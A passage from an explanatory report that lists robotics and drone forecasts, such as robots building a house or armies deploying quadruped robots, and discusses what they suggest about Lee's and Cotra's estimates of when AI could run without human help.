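| When could robots of a general kind put up a small house without human help? | August 2032 | 16 |
| Will anyone launch a $500 billion project to expand robot manufacturing before 2031? | 80% | 31 |
| What share of the world's high-precision reducers will Chinese companies ship by the end of 2030? | 67.3% | 11 |
| How many robotics companies will reach a value above $100 billion before 2032? | 4.5 | 15 |
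| What is the most drone deliveries anyone will count in one year before 2031? | 500 million | 12 |
| Will an army deploy at least 5,000 four-legged robots in a war zone before 2031? | 50% | 85 |
| Will Russian or Ukrainian forces deploy a million unmanned ground vehicles in one year before 2031? | 25% | 53 |

The house is the most informative of these for Lee and Cotra, since building one takes many different skills on a site that changes every day. If robots could build a house in 2032, Lee's median of 50 years for self-sufficient AI would look much too long, although the robots might still be expensive and break often. A $500 billion project would show that investors or governments were willing to pay, but not that the robots worked.

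Forecasters expect robots to be able to assemble a computer before they can build a house. In June 2026, the forecast date on Metaculus' *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer* was August 2030. The estimated chance of a general-purpose robot that learns new tasks from video and costs less than $20,000 before 2030 rose from 45% in October 2025 to 74% by July 2026, according to Metaculus' *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot*.

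Most of these forecasts come from a few dozen people or fewer, and they don't always agree. In October 2025, Metaculus' *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024) put sales of humanoids for housework at 3.47 million before 2031. If shipments grew steadily between Bank of America's two figures, companies would ship only about 2.4 million humanoids for all purposes from 2026 to 2030.

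The questions in the table don't cover how long a robot runs between breakdowns, how many people AI still needs, or Cotra's other route to self-sufficient AI, through microscopic machines that copy themselves. She said this route made it hard to name observations that would settle the matter. Forecasters could still ask when a laboratory will build a structure of a thousand atoms without an error, when a molecular tool will first make another tool, and how many rounds of experiments an AI needs to develop a material that took people a hundred rounds.
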